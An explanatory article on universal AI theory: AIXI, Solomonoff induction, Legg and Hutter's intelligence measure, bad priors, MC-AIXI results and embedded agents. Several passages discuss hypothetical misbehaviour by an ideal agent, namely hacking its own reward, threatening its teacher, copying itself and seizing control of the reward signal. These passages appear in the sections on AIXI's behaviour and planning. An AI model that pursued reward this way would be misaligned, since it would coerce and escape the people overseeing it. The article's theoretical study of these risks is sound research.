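# Universal AI theorists on superintelligence and its dangers: Hutter, Schmidhuber and Legg

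## The people, the institutes and the basic ideas

Universal artificial intelligence, or universal AI, is a mathematical theory of machines that do well in every environment a computer could in principle simulate. A small group of theorists developed it from about 2000, first at a research institute near Lugano, Switzerland, and later also in Canberra. Marcus Hutter, who earned his physics doctorate in Munich, defined AIXI, an ideal agent with unlimited computing power that learns about its surroundings as it acts. His doctoral student Shane Legg worked with him on a numerical measure of intelligence for any agent, and later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the institute's scientific director, designed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites any part of itself once it has proved the rewrite useful.

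This work is relevant to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability at virtually all tasks. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer could ever finish its calculations. But because it is defined exactly, mathematicians can prove things about how it would behave, including how it might go wrong.

### Lugano and Canberra

The Italian philanthropist Angelo Dalle Molle founded the Lugano institute, IDSIA, in 1988. According to USI, the University of Lugano, he wanted research free from university bureaucracy. In 1993 the canton was considering closing IDSIA and sent an official, Mauro Martinoni, to inspect it. He came away hopeful, as he recalled at an anniversary event described by USI (2023). About five years after his visit, IDSIA gained a secure footing through ties to both USI and the region's university of applied sciences.

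Schmidhuber, who had a doctorate from the Technical University of Munich, became scientific director of IDSIA in March 1995, according to KAUST, the Saudi university he joined in 2021 while keeping his IDSIA post. Universal AI was only one of the institute's interests. *IDSIA*, a partner page from the cognitive-science project MindRACES, lists "optimal universal artificial intelligence" alongside neural networks, robotics and operations research. Schmidhuber's group became far better known for its neural networks.

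Hutter joined the institute in Lugano in 2000, apparently having already worked out his main idea. He set out AIXI that April in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), and the reference list of *Algorithmic Randomness as Foundation of Inductive Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence* (2011) gives Munich as that report's place of origin. Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), dates the work to the late 1990s. In Lugano, Hutter had time to turn the 62-page report into a book, and he began working with Legg.

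Legg did nearly all of his doctoral research at IDSIA, over four years, on two grants from the Swiss National Science Foundation. He thanked the foundation for backing "blue-sky research" that many funders would not support. The university accepted the thesis on 17 June 2008, with Schmidhuber on the committee. By then Hutter, the supervisor, had a post at the Australian National University in Canberra. A 2009 talk notice from IDSIA lists him as a former senior researcher, an associate professor at the Australian National University and an adjunct at NICTA, an Australian research centre.

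Work on the theory continued in Canberra, where Hutter supervised more doctoral students, including Tor Lattimore and Jan Leike, and worked with colleagues on simplified versions of AIXI that ordinary computers could run. He moved to DeepMind in London in 2019, according to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, and remains an honorary professor in Canberra.

### An unfashionable subject

Legg chose his title to provoke. He wrote that superintelligence was "almost taboo" among researchers; his colleagues thought it belonged in science fiction, and assured the public that the best computer was perhaps as smart as an ant. He blamed the field's past disappointments. In 1965 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would do any work a man can do. They didn't, funders cut their support, and the commercial "expert systems" of the 1980s disappointed people again. Some researchers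 stopped calling their work artificial intelligence.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) gave more everyday reasons why his colleagues avoided even defining intelligence. The topic is old, hard and politically charged, and people can build narrow applications without a definition. Most AI researchers are computer scientists who care more about algorithms than foundations, and many of them believed that no mathematical definition was possible. Hutter also thought the field had made a mistake early on by choosing logical deduction over learning from uncertain evidence, though he admitted that his version of the history was a caricature.

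Both men were describing the neglect of their own subject, so it seems fair to treat their accounts with some caution. Legg himself noted signs of growing interest, such as workshops on human-level AI and press coverage of his work with Hutter. His case for taking the subject seriously didn't depend on the field's attitude to it. He argued that if there is even a small chance of superintelligent machines in the foreseeable future, the consequences would be so large that people should start thinking about them early, since ethical debate moves slowly. The field's attitude has since reversed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a DeepMind report co-authored by Legg and Hutter, describes human-level AI as a concrete target for the next decade at many of the largest AI organisations.

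### Agents, rewards and policies

The theory starts from an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to accumulate reward.

Legg illustrates the loop with a coin game. In each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and, before they settle, the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing.

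A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history of actions, observations and rewards. "Always guess one" is a policy, and for fair coins it is the best one. Exactly one head comes up half the time, so the policy earns 50 cents a round on average, while guessing none or two would earn 25. If each coin instead lands heads with probability *p*, two heads come up with probability *p*² and exactly one with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so "always guess two" becomes the better policy once *p* passes two thirds. A player who doesn't know *p* has to watch the coins for a while and adjust. Universal AI deals with a much larger version of this problem, in which the agent doesn't know the rules of the game either.

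"Accumulate reward" is also vaguer than it looks. Legg compares an agent that earns 0.5 per round from the start with one that explores for 90 rounds, averaging only 0.1, and then earns 1 in every round after that. The first agent leads by 50 to 19 after 100 rounds, but the explorer leads by 919 to 500 after 1,000. Which agent is better depends on how much later rewards count, so the theorists apply a discount. If each round counts for a fixed fraction of the round before, the explorer does better only when that fraction is above roughly 0.991.

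### Programs and complexity

The group wanted an agent for all environments, but limited "all" to those a computer can compute. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's mathematical model of a computer, follows a fixed table of rules while reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. Legg suggests picturing an ordinary computer with infinite memory that never breaks down. A *universal* Turing machine can run any program. Something is computable if some program can work it out in a finite number of steps. Every digit of π is computable in this sense, even though the digits never end.

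Other questions cannot be answered correctly in every case by any program. The classic example, called the halting problem, is whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always answered this correctly. A programmer could then write a second program that runs H on the second program's own code and does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "loops". H gets that program wrong either way, so H cannot exist. This result is a large part of why the ideal machines in this theory cannot be built.

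Kolmogorov complexity is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given object on a fixed universal computer, the reference machine. A string of a million 1s is long but very simple. Legg gives a 28-character line of code in C that prints 1s without end, and estimates that a program for the digits of π would be at least ten times as long. The shortest program for a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has to contain more or less the whole record.

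Nearly all strings are about as complex as they are long, because there are too few short programs to produce them. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than *n* − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

The choice of reference machine changes the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, though that number can be large, because any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program. The halting problem is a more serious difficulty. Finding the shortest program would require testing every shorter candidate, and there is no general way to tell whether the ones still running will ever finish. In practice one can only lower the estimate as shorter programs are found, which file compressors do crudely.

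### Weighing hypotheses

Asked what comes after 1, 3, 5, 7, most people would answer 9. But the formula 2*n* − 1 + (*n* − 1)(*n* − 2)(*n* − 3)(*n* − 4) also gives 1, 3, 5, 7, and its next value is 33. Both hypotheses fit the data, but hardly anyone would bet on 33. This preference follows Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest hypothesis that fits the observations is the most likely. It is named after the medieval friar William of Ockham.

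The group paired it with an older principle from the Greek philosopher Epicurus, which is to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence. In Legg's example, a parent comes home to find a chair against the refrigerator and some cookies missing. The daughter is the obvious suspect. An unusually short burglar is a less plausible explanation, but it also fits, and a parent who has ruled it out entirely will have trouble explaining why the television is missing too.

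Bayesian updating combines the two principles arithmetically. Each hypothesis starts with a prior probability. After an observation, one multiplies each prior by the probability of that observation under the hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. For example, a coin may be fair, double-headed or double-tailed, with a prior of one third for each. It then lands heads four times in a row. The probability of this is 1/16 for a fair coin, 1 for a double-headed coin and zero for a double-tailed coin. After rescaling, the probabilities are 1/17 for fair, 16/17 for double-headed and zero for double-tailed. Averaging the predictions of the two remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, gives a 33/34 probability that the next toss will be heads.

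Three hypotheses can be given equal prior weights, but infinitely many cannot, because the weights must add up to 1. In the 1960s the American researcher Ray Solomonoff based the weights on program length instead, so that each extra bit in a hypothesis's shortest program halves its starting weight. An explanation whose shortest program is ten bits longer than its rival's therefore starts with about a thousandth of the rival's weight. This makes Occam's razor quantitative, and it also satisfies Epicurus's principle, because no hypothesis starts with zero weight. Prediction with all computable hypotheses, weighted this way, is called Solomonoff induction. Hutter extended it from prediction to choosing actions.

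### Starting from the ideal

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) began by assuming unlimited computing power. He pointed out that this makes perfect chess trivial, because the computer can search every line of play, but not driving a car or surviving in the wild, because nobody has said precisely what those problems are. So he planned to write down exactly what an ideal agent would do, however much computation it needed, and work on approximations afterwards.

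Hutter calls this approach top-down. Chess is a fair analogy, because the rule for perfect play is short, no computer can carry it out in full, and chess programs got good by approximating it. Most AI research runs bottom-up. Researchers build an algorithm, try it on toy problems, improve it and see what else it can do. Their findings describe a system that exists, but may not hold for a more capable successor. A theorem about an ideal agent covers every machine that meets the definition, though nobody may ever build one.

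The method does produce results about real computers. Legg wanted to know how close a real program could come to Solomonoff's ideal predictor, and his easiest result has a short proof. For any program that predicts the next bit of a sequence, one can generate a sequence by running the program at every step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, and the predictor gets every bit wrong. So no real program, on any hardware, can learn to predict all computable sequences. Legg also showed that very powerful predictors must be complex, which rules out a short program that is extremely good at everything.

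Results about AIXI's behavior are harder to get. Hutter imagined a humanoid robot with AIXI for a brain, let loose in society, whose reward depends on its battery level, the state of its body and the approval of a teacher. He asked whether it would hack its own reward system, threaten the teacher to get more reward, or copy itself. His answers in 2012 were mostly hunches ("likely yes", "likely no"), and he called the area essentially unexplored. But he insisted that the questions have definite answers, because AIXI is completely defined and one can in principle work out what it would do. Twelve years later, in the abstract of a talk on safety in *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, he called AIXI and its variants "ideally suited" to such questions.

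Hutter sometimes goes further. According to a talk abstract from AIML (2025), a machine-learning institute in Adelaide, the theory reduces "all conceptual AI problems to pure computational questions". That looks too strong. Even in the coin game, somebody had to decide that a correct guess earns a dollar, and computation could not have made that decision. Most of the danger from a powerful agent may lie in the questions of what its reward should be and who controls it.

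Studying AIXI may help us understand the dangers of real machines because its faults cannot come from stupidity. If an agent with unlimited foresight still does something terrible in pursuit of reward, then more computing power will not fix a real machine that pursues reward in the same way. But real machines may not pursue reward in the same way. They have limited computing power, they are physical parts of the world they act on, and training may leave them with aims that no one wrote down. Any of these differences could mean that a proof about AIXI does not hold for real machines, or that they lack the fault it describes. Nobody can build AIXI, and it is an open question how much we can learn from it about dangerous machines that might be built.

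## AIXI, a mathematical definition of an optimal agent

AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible future under each course of action, and the planner picks the action with the highest expected reward. Researchers took well over a decade to work out the consequences of this one-line definition, some of which were unwelcome.

### Prediction

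Suppose an unknown process μ is producing a stream of bits. The process may be partly random, like a biased coin, but some program can compute its probabilities. Solomonoff's predictor gives every such process *h* a starting weight of 2⁻ᴷ⁽ʰ⁾, where *K*(*h*) is the Kolmogorov complexity of *h*. Its probability for a string of bits *x* is the weighted sum over all hypotheses,

ξ(*x*) = Σ 2⁻ᴷ⁽ʰ⁾ *h*(*x*),

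and its probability that a 1 comes next is ξ(*x*1) / ξ(*x*). The division does the updating, since a hypothesis that gave low probability to the bits seen so far contributes little to either sum. The weights cannot add up to more than 1, because on the reference machine no valid program is the opening stretch of another.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that this predictor learns fast. Its squared error at each step is the square of the difference between its probability for the next bit and the true probability. As Legg presents the result, the expected total of these squared errors over the infinite stream is at most (ln 2 / 2) × *K*(μ), or about 0.35 for each bit in the shortest program for μ. If that program is 100 bits long, the expected total is at most 34.7. An error of 0.1 adds 0.01 to the total, so the expected number of errors of 0.1 or more is at most about 3,500, however long the stream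 runs.

The proof relies mainly on the true process μ being one of the hypotheses. This means ξ(*x*) is always at least μ(*x*) multiplied by the starting weight of μ, because the other hypotheses, however wrong, can only add to the sum.

The result also depends on the predictor's guesses having no effect on the stream, so a bad guess does harm only at the step where it is made.

### Planning

To get from a predictor to an agent, Hutter let the hypotheses take actions as input. Each hypothesis is now a program *q* that reads the agent's actions and outputs what the agent perceives, meaning an observation and a reward. Written on one line, much as Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009) write it in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, AIXI's action at step *t* is

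```
aₜ = arg max  Σ   max    Σ    …  max  Σ  (rₜ + … + rₘ)  Σ  2^−ℓ(q)
          aₜ  xₜ  aₜ₊₁  xₜ₊₁      aₘ  xₘ                q
```

Here *a* is an action, *x* is a perception, *r* is the reward contained in that perception, ℓ(*q*) is the length of program *q*, and *m* is the last step whose reward the agent counts.

The line is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program that, when fed the agent's past and imagined future actions, reproduces everything the agent has perceived so far and then one particular imagined future. Short programs count for more, so the sum measures how plausible that future is. The bracket before it is the reward the agent would collect in that future. Each remaining Σ averages over what the agent might perceive at some step, and each "max" assumes that the agent will then choose its best action given what it has perceived. "Arg max" picks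 the present action that gives the whole calculation its highest value. A chess program that looks several moves ahead similarly alternates between its own moves and its opponent's, but AIXI deals with an unknown world that may not be working against it.

Suppose that only two programs, of 3 and 5 bits, fit everything the agent has seen. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, which rescale to 0.8 and 0.2. A safe action gives a reward of 0.5 under both programs. A risky action gives 1 under the 3-bit program and 0 under the 5-bit one. With one round left, the risky action's expected reward is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, so the agent takes it. If an observation refutes the 3-bit program, that program's weight drops to zero, the risky action's expected reward also falls to zero, and the agent chooses the safe action.

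If we swap the two lengths, taking the risk brings a reward only under the less likely program. In a single round its expected reward is 0.2, less than the 0.5 from playing safe, so the agent plays safe. With *n* rounds left, however, one try shows the agent which program is right. With probability 0.2 it gets 1 in every round, and with probability 0.8 it gets nothing in the first round and 0.5 in each of the others. The average total is 0.6*n* − 0.4, against 0.5*n* for always playing safe, so the agent experiments whenever more than four rounds remain. AIXI needs no separate rule for exploring, because the calculation already includes the value of information. The calculation also counts only the reward received, regardless of how it was produced, which gives AIXI an incentive to seize control of the reward signal.

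### What is proved

An agent that acts can make mistakes it cannot undo. Legg, following Hutter, describes an agent facing two unmarked doors. One leads to a heaven of plentiful reward, the other to a hell with none, and there is no way back. An agent that knew the layout would always choose correctly, but AIXI, like any agent without that knowledge, can only guess. The choice that works in this world fails in a second world where the doors are switched, so no agent can do as well as possible in every world. Hutter therefore looked for weaker kinds of optimality.

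Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal: no other agent does at least as well in every computable environment and strictly better in at least one. He also proved a stronger, "balanced" version, in which if another agent does better than AIXI in some environments, its weighted losses in others are at least as large as its weighted gains. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), balanced Pareto optimality is equivalent to having the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence.

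Even with these guarantees, AIXI can perform poorly in any particular world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that many agents do better than AIXI on Earth because they start out knowing a lot about it. A purpose-built driving system, for example, would be a safer driver than AIXI, at least at first, even though it would do worse at everything else.

Hutter's convergence theorem is more informative. It applies to any class of environments in which some general agent eventually performs as well as one that knew its environment from the start. The version of AIXI whose mixture covers exactly that class will also eventually perform that well. Legg showed that many familiar problems meet this condition under reasonable assumptions, including sequence prediction, repeated games and choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Roughly, the agent can always recover from a mistake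 in these problems.

The class of all computable environments does not meet the condition, because it contains both arrangements of the two doors. The theorem therefore does not cover AIXI with its full mixture, which is what people usually mean by the name. Laurent Orseau later proved that in some computable environments this agent does not become optimal, even in the long run. The agent is certain to learn, in the limit, to predict the rewards of its own way of acting, but it may never find out what would have happened if it had acted differently.

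There is also no general guarantee that AIXI learns quickly. Legg imagines *N* buttons, one of which gives a reward every time the agent presses it. With 1,024 buttons, ten bits are enough to specify the right one, and a Solomonoff predictor would need only a few errors to learn that much information. An agent, however, has to try the buttons one by one, and will press about 500 wrong ones on average. Each extra bit doubles the number of buttons to search. Legg called the lack of results on learning speed "a significant weakness in the theory of universal agents".

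### Priors that ruin the agent

The choice of reference machine matters little for prediction, because a different machine raises the error bound by at most a fixed amount. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI is not similarly robust, although many people had assumed it was.

A small change to the two-program example shows why. Suppose that, in the version where the 3-bit program predicts that the risk will fail, it also predicts that a single risky action ends all reward forever. Trying the risk is now worth 0.2*n*, against 0.5*n* for playing safe, so the agent never tries it, however many rounds remain. Both programs predict the same reward for the safe action, so nothing the agent sees will change how it weighs them.

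Leike and Hutter built this trap for any computable policy. They construct an environment that behaves just like AIXI's usual mixture of worlds as long as the agent follows the policy, and sends it to hell at the first deviation. They choose a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the usual mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. While the agent follows the policy, the two make identical predictions, so their relative weights stay fixed. Deviating can earn reward only if the usual mixture is right, so its expected reward is less than ε on a scale where 1 is perfect. With ε = 0.01, AIXI sticks to the policy as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from doing so. They call this prior dogmatic. If the policy is to predict only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI will do that forever, which is worse than random guessing.

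Another of their priors applies to an agent that considers only a finite number of steps. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with a random bit string before passing them to the environment. On average over all possible strings, the agent's actions make no difference to what it perceives, so AIXI rates every policy equally and may as well act arbitrarily.

The same paper showed that Pareto optimality means little, because every policy is Pareto optimal over the computable environments. Suppose someone proposes a policy as better than the one an agent is following. At some point the two policies must choose different actions. Some computable environment leads to exactly that point, then rewards the agent's choice forever and punishes the other. The proposed policy is therefore worse in at least one environment, and the same argument protects any policy, including doing nothing. Balanced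 Pareto optimality does distinguish between policies, but the ranking depends on the reference machine. Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI is "a relative theory" and that no remaining optimality result is both objective and non-trivial.

The objection that these machines are contrived seems fair, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to find one in 2010 by looking at how easily universal machines simulate one another, and proved that the distribution he was looking for does not exist. Requiring the machine to be close to some standard machine leaves open which standard to choose, and may not even exclude the bad cases. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs, and the translation in the other direction is also fairly short if the policy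 is simple.

The underlying problem is too little exploration. An agent that discounts the future has to start exploiting its knowledge early, when that knowledge is mostly its prior. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp adds periods of deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum whatever the reference machine. But Leike and Hutter doubted that this kind of optimality is the right goal. BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the definition of optimality by falling into a trap, because once all its options are equally bad, any choice among them is optimal. In a powerful machine in the real world, such exploration could do more harm than exploring too little.

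### Cutting AIXI down to size

AIXI cannot run on any computer. Its predictions require a sum over all programs that fit the past, and the halting problem means no procedure can compute that sum exactly. Even with a simple, computable model of the world, AIXI would have too many possible futures to search. With 4 possible actions and 16 possible perceptions per step, the next ten steps could go in about 10¹⁸ ways.

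Hutter's own computable version of AIXI is AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and gives a proven lower bound on its strategy's expected reward, and AIXI*tl* follows the program with the highest bound. The agent is computable but still unusable, because there are too many programs to consider. A forty-character line of code takes up 320 bits, and there are around 10⁹⁶ strings of that length.

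Veness and colleagues gave up generality instead. Their agent, MC-AIXI, replaces the mixture of all programs with a mixture of simple statistical models, which predict each bit from at most the last 96 bits of the history. Simpler models get more weight, as in Solomonoff's scheme. To plan, the agent samples between 250 and 25,000 possible futures per decision, depending on the game, and concentrates on the branches that look promising. It is not given the rules of any game. The table gives its average reward per step after training, beside that of an agent with the same predictor but a cruder planner, which tries each immediate action and assumes random play afterwards.

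| Game | Task | Steps of training | MC-AIXI | Cruder planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor maze | Reach one of four cells with no clue to location | 5,000 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | Find cheese, seeing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door that hides gold and not a tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Extended Tiger | The same, but listen sitting down and stand up to open | 50,000 | 3.97 | −0.97 |
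| 4 × 4 grid | Reach a corner with no clue to location | 25,000 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent's habit | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an expert strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

In rock-paper-scissors, MC-AIXI averaged 0.25 a round, the best possible average against its opponent. The opponent plays at random, except that after winning with rock it always plays rock again. The best strategy is to keep playing scissors until the opponent wins with rock, and then to play paper. In Kuhn poker, MC-AIXI also reached the theoretical maximum of 1/18, or about 0.06. Extended Tiger was the only game in which careful planning made a large difference, and Veness and colleagues suspected that most of their games tested learning more than planning.

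They also tried a version of Pac-Man with about 10⁶⁰ possible states, in which the agent could sense only nearby walls, whatever was in its direct line of sight, and a rough smell of food. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It didn't learn to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes dithered in long empty corridors.

This was the first practical agent derived directly from AIXI, and it matched or beat two rival learning algorithms on the smaller games. But Veness and colleagues did not expect it to cope with real images or sound. They also had to make it act at random during training, because planning far enough ahead to explore as AIXI does took too much computation. Their results therefore support AIXI's approach to learning and planning more strongly than its approach to exploration.

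### Why strong predictors must be complex

Legg showed that very powerful predictors must be complex. He considered the sequences that programs of up to *n* bits can generate, and counted a predictor as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making errors on it. Any predictor that can learn all of these sequences must itself be at least about *n* bits long.

The proof uses a sequence in which each bit is the opposite of a given predictor's output. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor's code and flipping each prediction, which adds only a few bits. So for any predictor of *k* bits, a program of not much more than *k* bits can generate a sequence that the predictor gets wrong. If the predictor can handle every sequence generated by programs of up to *n* bits, then *k* cannot be much below *n*.

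Predictors close to this minimum length exist. One of them stores the number of programs of up to *n* bits that produce output forever. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of up to *n* bits in parallel and waits, possibly for an extremely long time, until that many have produced enough output to include the next bit. It then copies that bit from the first program whose output matches the past bits.

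When *n* is large, no proof can certify that a particular predictor works at level *n*. If such a proof existed, a program could find it by searching through all possible proofs, and then print the predictor. The program would contain little besides the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write down, so it would be a very short description of the predictor. This contradicts the fact that a predictor that works at level *n* has no description much shorter than *n* bits. Legg estimated that the barrier appears at around *n* = 1,000, and concluded that the development of very general predictors would have to become mainly experimental.

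That conclusion may be too pessimistic. In the same chapter of his thesis, Legg also proved that one short, fixed program can learn every sequence whose *n*th bit takes fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute, once *n* is large enough. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore ones nobody could generate in practice. These theorems don't rule out a short program that could learn to predict everything that actually happens in the world, given enough data and time. The program in the proof is impractical, though, because after 100 bits of data it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each.

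### An agent outside its world

Perrier (2025), in *Quantum AIXI*, lists four long-standing criticisms of AIXI: its impossible computing demands, its neglect of limited resources, its choice of prior, and the boundary it draws between the agent and the world. The agent sends actions across this boundary and receives perceptions back, but nothing in the environment can alter how it chooses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare this to a person playing a video game, who presses buttons and watches the screen but does not believe that the game is simulating them. A real machine is more like a character in the game, because its processor obeys the same physics as everything else, and someone can damage it, copy it or switch it off.

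This objection also has a mathematical side. AIXI's hypotheses are limited to environments that programs can compute or at least approximate from below, and AIXI itself is harder to compute than any of them. Its hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains AIXI itself or another AIXI, so the theory offers little insight into how two such agents would deal with each other.

The obvious repair is to have the agent predict its own actions along with everything else, using one Solomonoff mixture for the whole history. Wyeth and Hutter found that this can fail even in a simple world where each perception repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the predictor's confidence in this pattern never becomes reliably high. Rescaling its probabilities so that they always sum to 1 fixes the problem in every deterministic environment, though perhaps not in random ones. The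 agent might never produce these worst-case sequences, so it is still unknown whether the simple repair would work in practice.

In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California made a more thorough repair using a "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about programs which may themselves consult the device. They gave it to both the agent and the environments, so that the agent's hypotheses included the agent itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025), with Hutter again a co-author, builds on this work. Its agents hold beliefs about whole universes that include the agent itself, and predict both what they will perceive and what they will do.

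The agent's predictions can become accurate only if the true universe is among its hypotheses, which is hard to arrange when there are several agents. Suppose that Alice's hypotheses leave out Bob's policy. Adding it changes Alice's beliefs and therefore her best policy, which Bob's hypotheses may now leave out. Adding her new policy to Bob's hypotheses changes his policy in turn, and so on. Meulemans and colleagues define a predictor, the Reflective Universal Inductor, that can make consistent predictions about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor, and prove that it exists.

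Embedded agents also make different choices from AIXI. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose, so it cooperates. AIXI treats its actions as independent of everything else in the world, so it betrays the copy. Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational, and Meulemans and colleagues side with cooperation.

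This work answers the mathematical side of the objection quite well, since an agent can now have accurate beliefs about a universe that contains it. The physical side is harder, and the new agents are still idealisations. Wyeth and Hutter admire the earlier oracle-based agent but note that it has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. An agent that was really part of its world would have to think with a small part of that world's resources. Orseau and Mark Ring modelled the agent as just some bits in the memory of the computer that runs its universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little.

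### AIXI and pretrained predictors

Meulemans and colleagues also connect the theory to foundation models, the large pretrained networks behind today's chatbots and AI agents. A foundation model acting as an agent predicts a single stream of its own actions alternating with the world's responses, as their embedded Bayesian agents do. They therefore call these agents "an appealing theoretical model organism" for current AI agents. Genewein and colleagues more broadly place today's systems on a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in universal AI, an endpoint they describe as theoretically well understood.

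The resemblance is mostly one of form. Solomonoff's error bound holds because his mixture is certain to contain the true process. Training a network on a large body of text doesn't guarantee this, and Legg argued that no program could learn to predict every computable sequence. The networks also choose their actions differently. AIXI uses its predictor to compare possible futures, whereas developers, as Meulemans and colleagues point out, usually start with a pretrained predictor and then adjust it with rewards for what worked in the past. So the analogy gives some reason to apply the theory of ideal prediction to these systems, but less reason to expect them to plan for reward as AIXI does.

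Calling the endpoint itself "well understood" also seems an overstatement. Few results exist on how fast AIXI learns, and Leike and Hutter's theorems imply that each reference machine gives a different endpoint.

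## Universal intelligence, a scale with superintelligence near the top

AIXI is by definition the agent with the highest average expected reward across all computable environments, with simpler environments weighted more heavily. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) used the same average to score every other agent, from one that acts at random to a machine far beyond human ability, and called the score universal intelligence. It gives an exact meaning to "more intelligent than", which most discussions of superintelligence leave vague.

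### One definition out of seventy

Legg and Hutter started by collecting about 70 definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers, which Legg thought was the largest such collection. Most describe an individual that has to cope with surroundings it doesn't fully know and that can succeed or fail at something. One psychologist defined intelligence as the capacity "to learn or to profit by experience", another as adapting to new situations in life. Legg and Hutter summarized these definitions as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

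Their definition doesn't list mental faculties. Defining intelligence as abstract thinking, as the psychologist Lewis Terman did, just raises the question of how to define abstract thinking, and a machine might succeed by means that humans lack. They also rejected definitions that require an efficient use of resources. They argued that nobody would call a rat more intelligent than a human just because it could learn and solve problems equally well with a smaller brain. They didn't want a scale like IQ, which ranks a person against a population, because some machines might outperform others by many orders of magnitude and the population of machines keeps changing.

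### The formula

The score of a policy π is

```
Υ(π)  =  Σ  2^−K(μ) · V(π, μ)
         μ
```

Here μ is an environment, *K*(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity, and *V*(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward there. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1.

That cap replaces a discount. With a discount factor of 0.95 per round, an agent looks only about 20 rounds ahead, and for any such horizon some task requires looking further. Legg and Hutter didn't want the meaning of intelligence to depend on an arbitrary setting, so they let each environment determine how much early and late rewards are worth, for example by offering 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, and so on.

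The weights are those of Solomonoff induction, and they favour agents that follow Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter regard following it as part of intelligence, even when it leads to disaster. In their example, a stranger lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Every "yes" wins the note. By the thirteenth round any sensible player is answering "yes", but this time the stranger shoots anyone who does. A less intelligent player who missed the pattern might survive. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew, so a fair measure has to average over many worlds rather than rely on one outcome.

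A complex environment can be very easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. Legg and Hutter weight environments by complexity rather than difficulty because Occam's razor concerns the simplicity of an explanation, and an agent has to explain its world before it knows which parts matter.

The formula ranks simple agents much as one would expect. An agent that acts at random ranks near the bottom. An agent that records which action brought the most reward after each observation does better, and one that remembers two rounds instead of one does better still, because it can also learn patterns such as alternating between two buttons. An agent that looks two steps ahead ranks higher again. In a playground game, resting at the bottom of a slide earns a small reward every round, while climbing earns nothing but leads to a larger reward for sliding down. Climbing and sliding earns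 more than five times as much over two rounds as resting, but an agent that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move. AIXI, adapted to capped rewards, is at the top of the scale.

Specialised systems can score low on this measure. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, ranks below a program that can learn only the sequences 0000… and 1111…, because the programs that generate those sequences are far shorter than a program for chess. Legg admits that this is counterintuitive. He even concluded that, by this measure, AI research had gone backwards as it turned to increasingly specialised systems.

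### Changing the reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits, so their weights are 1/4, 1/16 and 1/64. A generalist that earns 0.5 in each scores 0.5 × (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0156), or about 0.164. A specialist that earns 1 in the third and nothing in the others scores about 0.016.

On a different reference machine, the first environment might take 6 bits and the third only 2. With both agents unchanged, the generalist still scores 0.164, but the specialist now scores 0.25 and wins.

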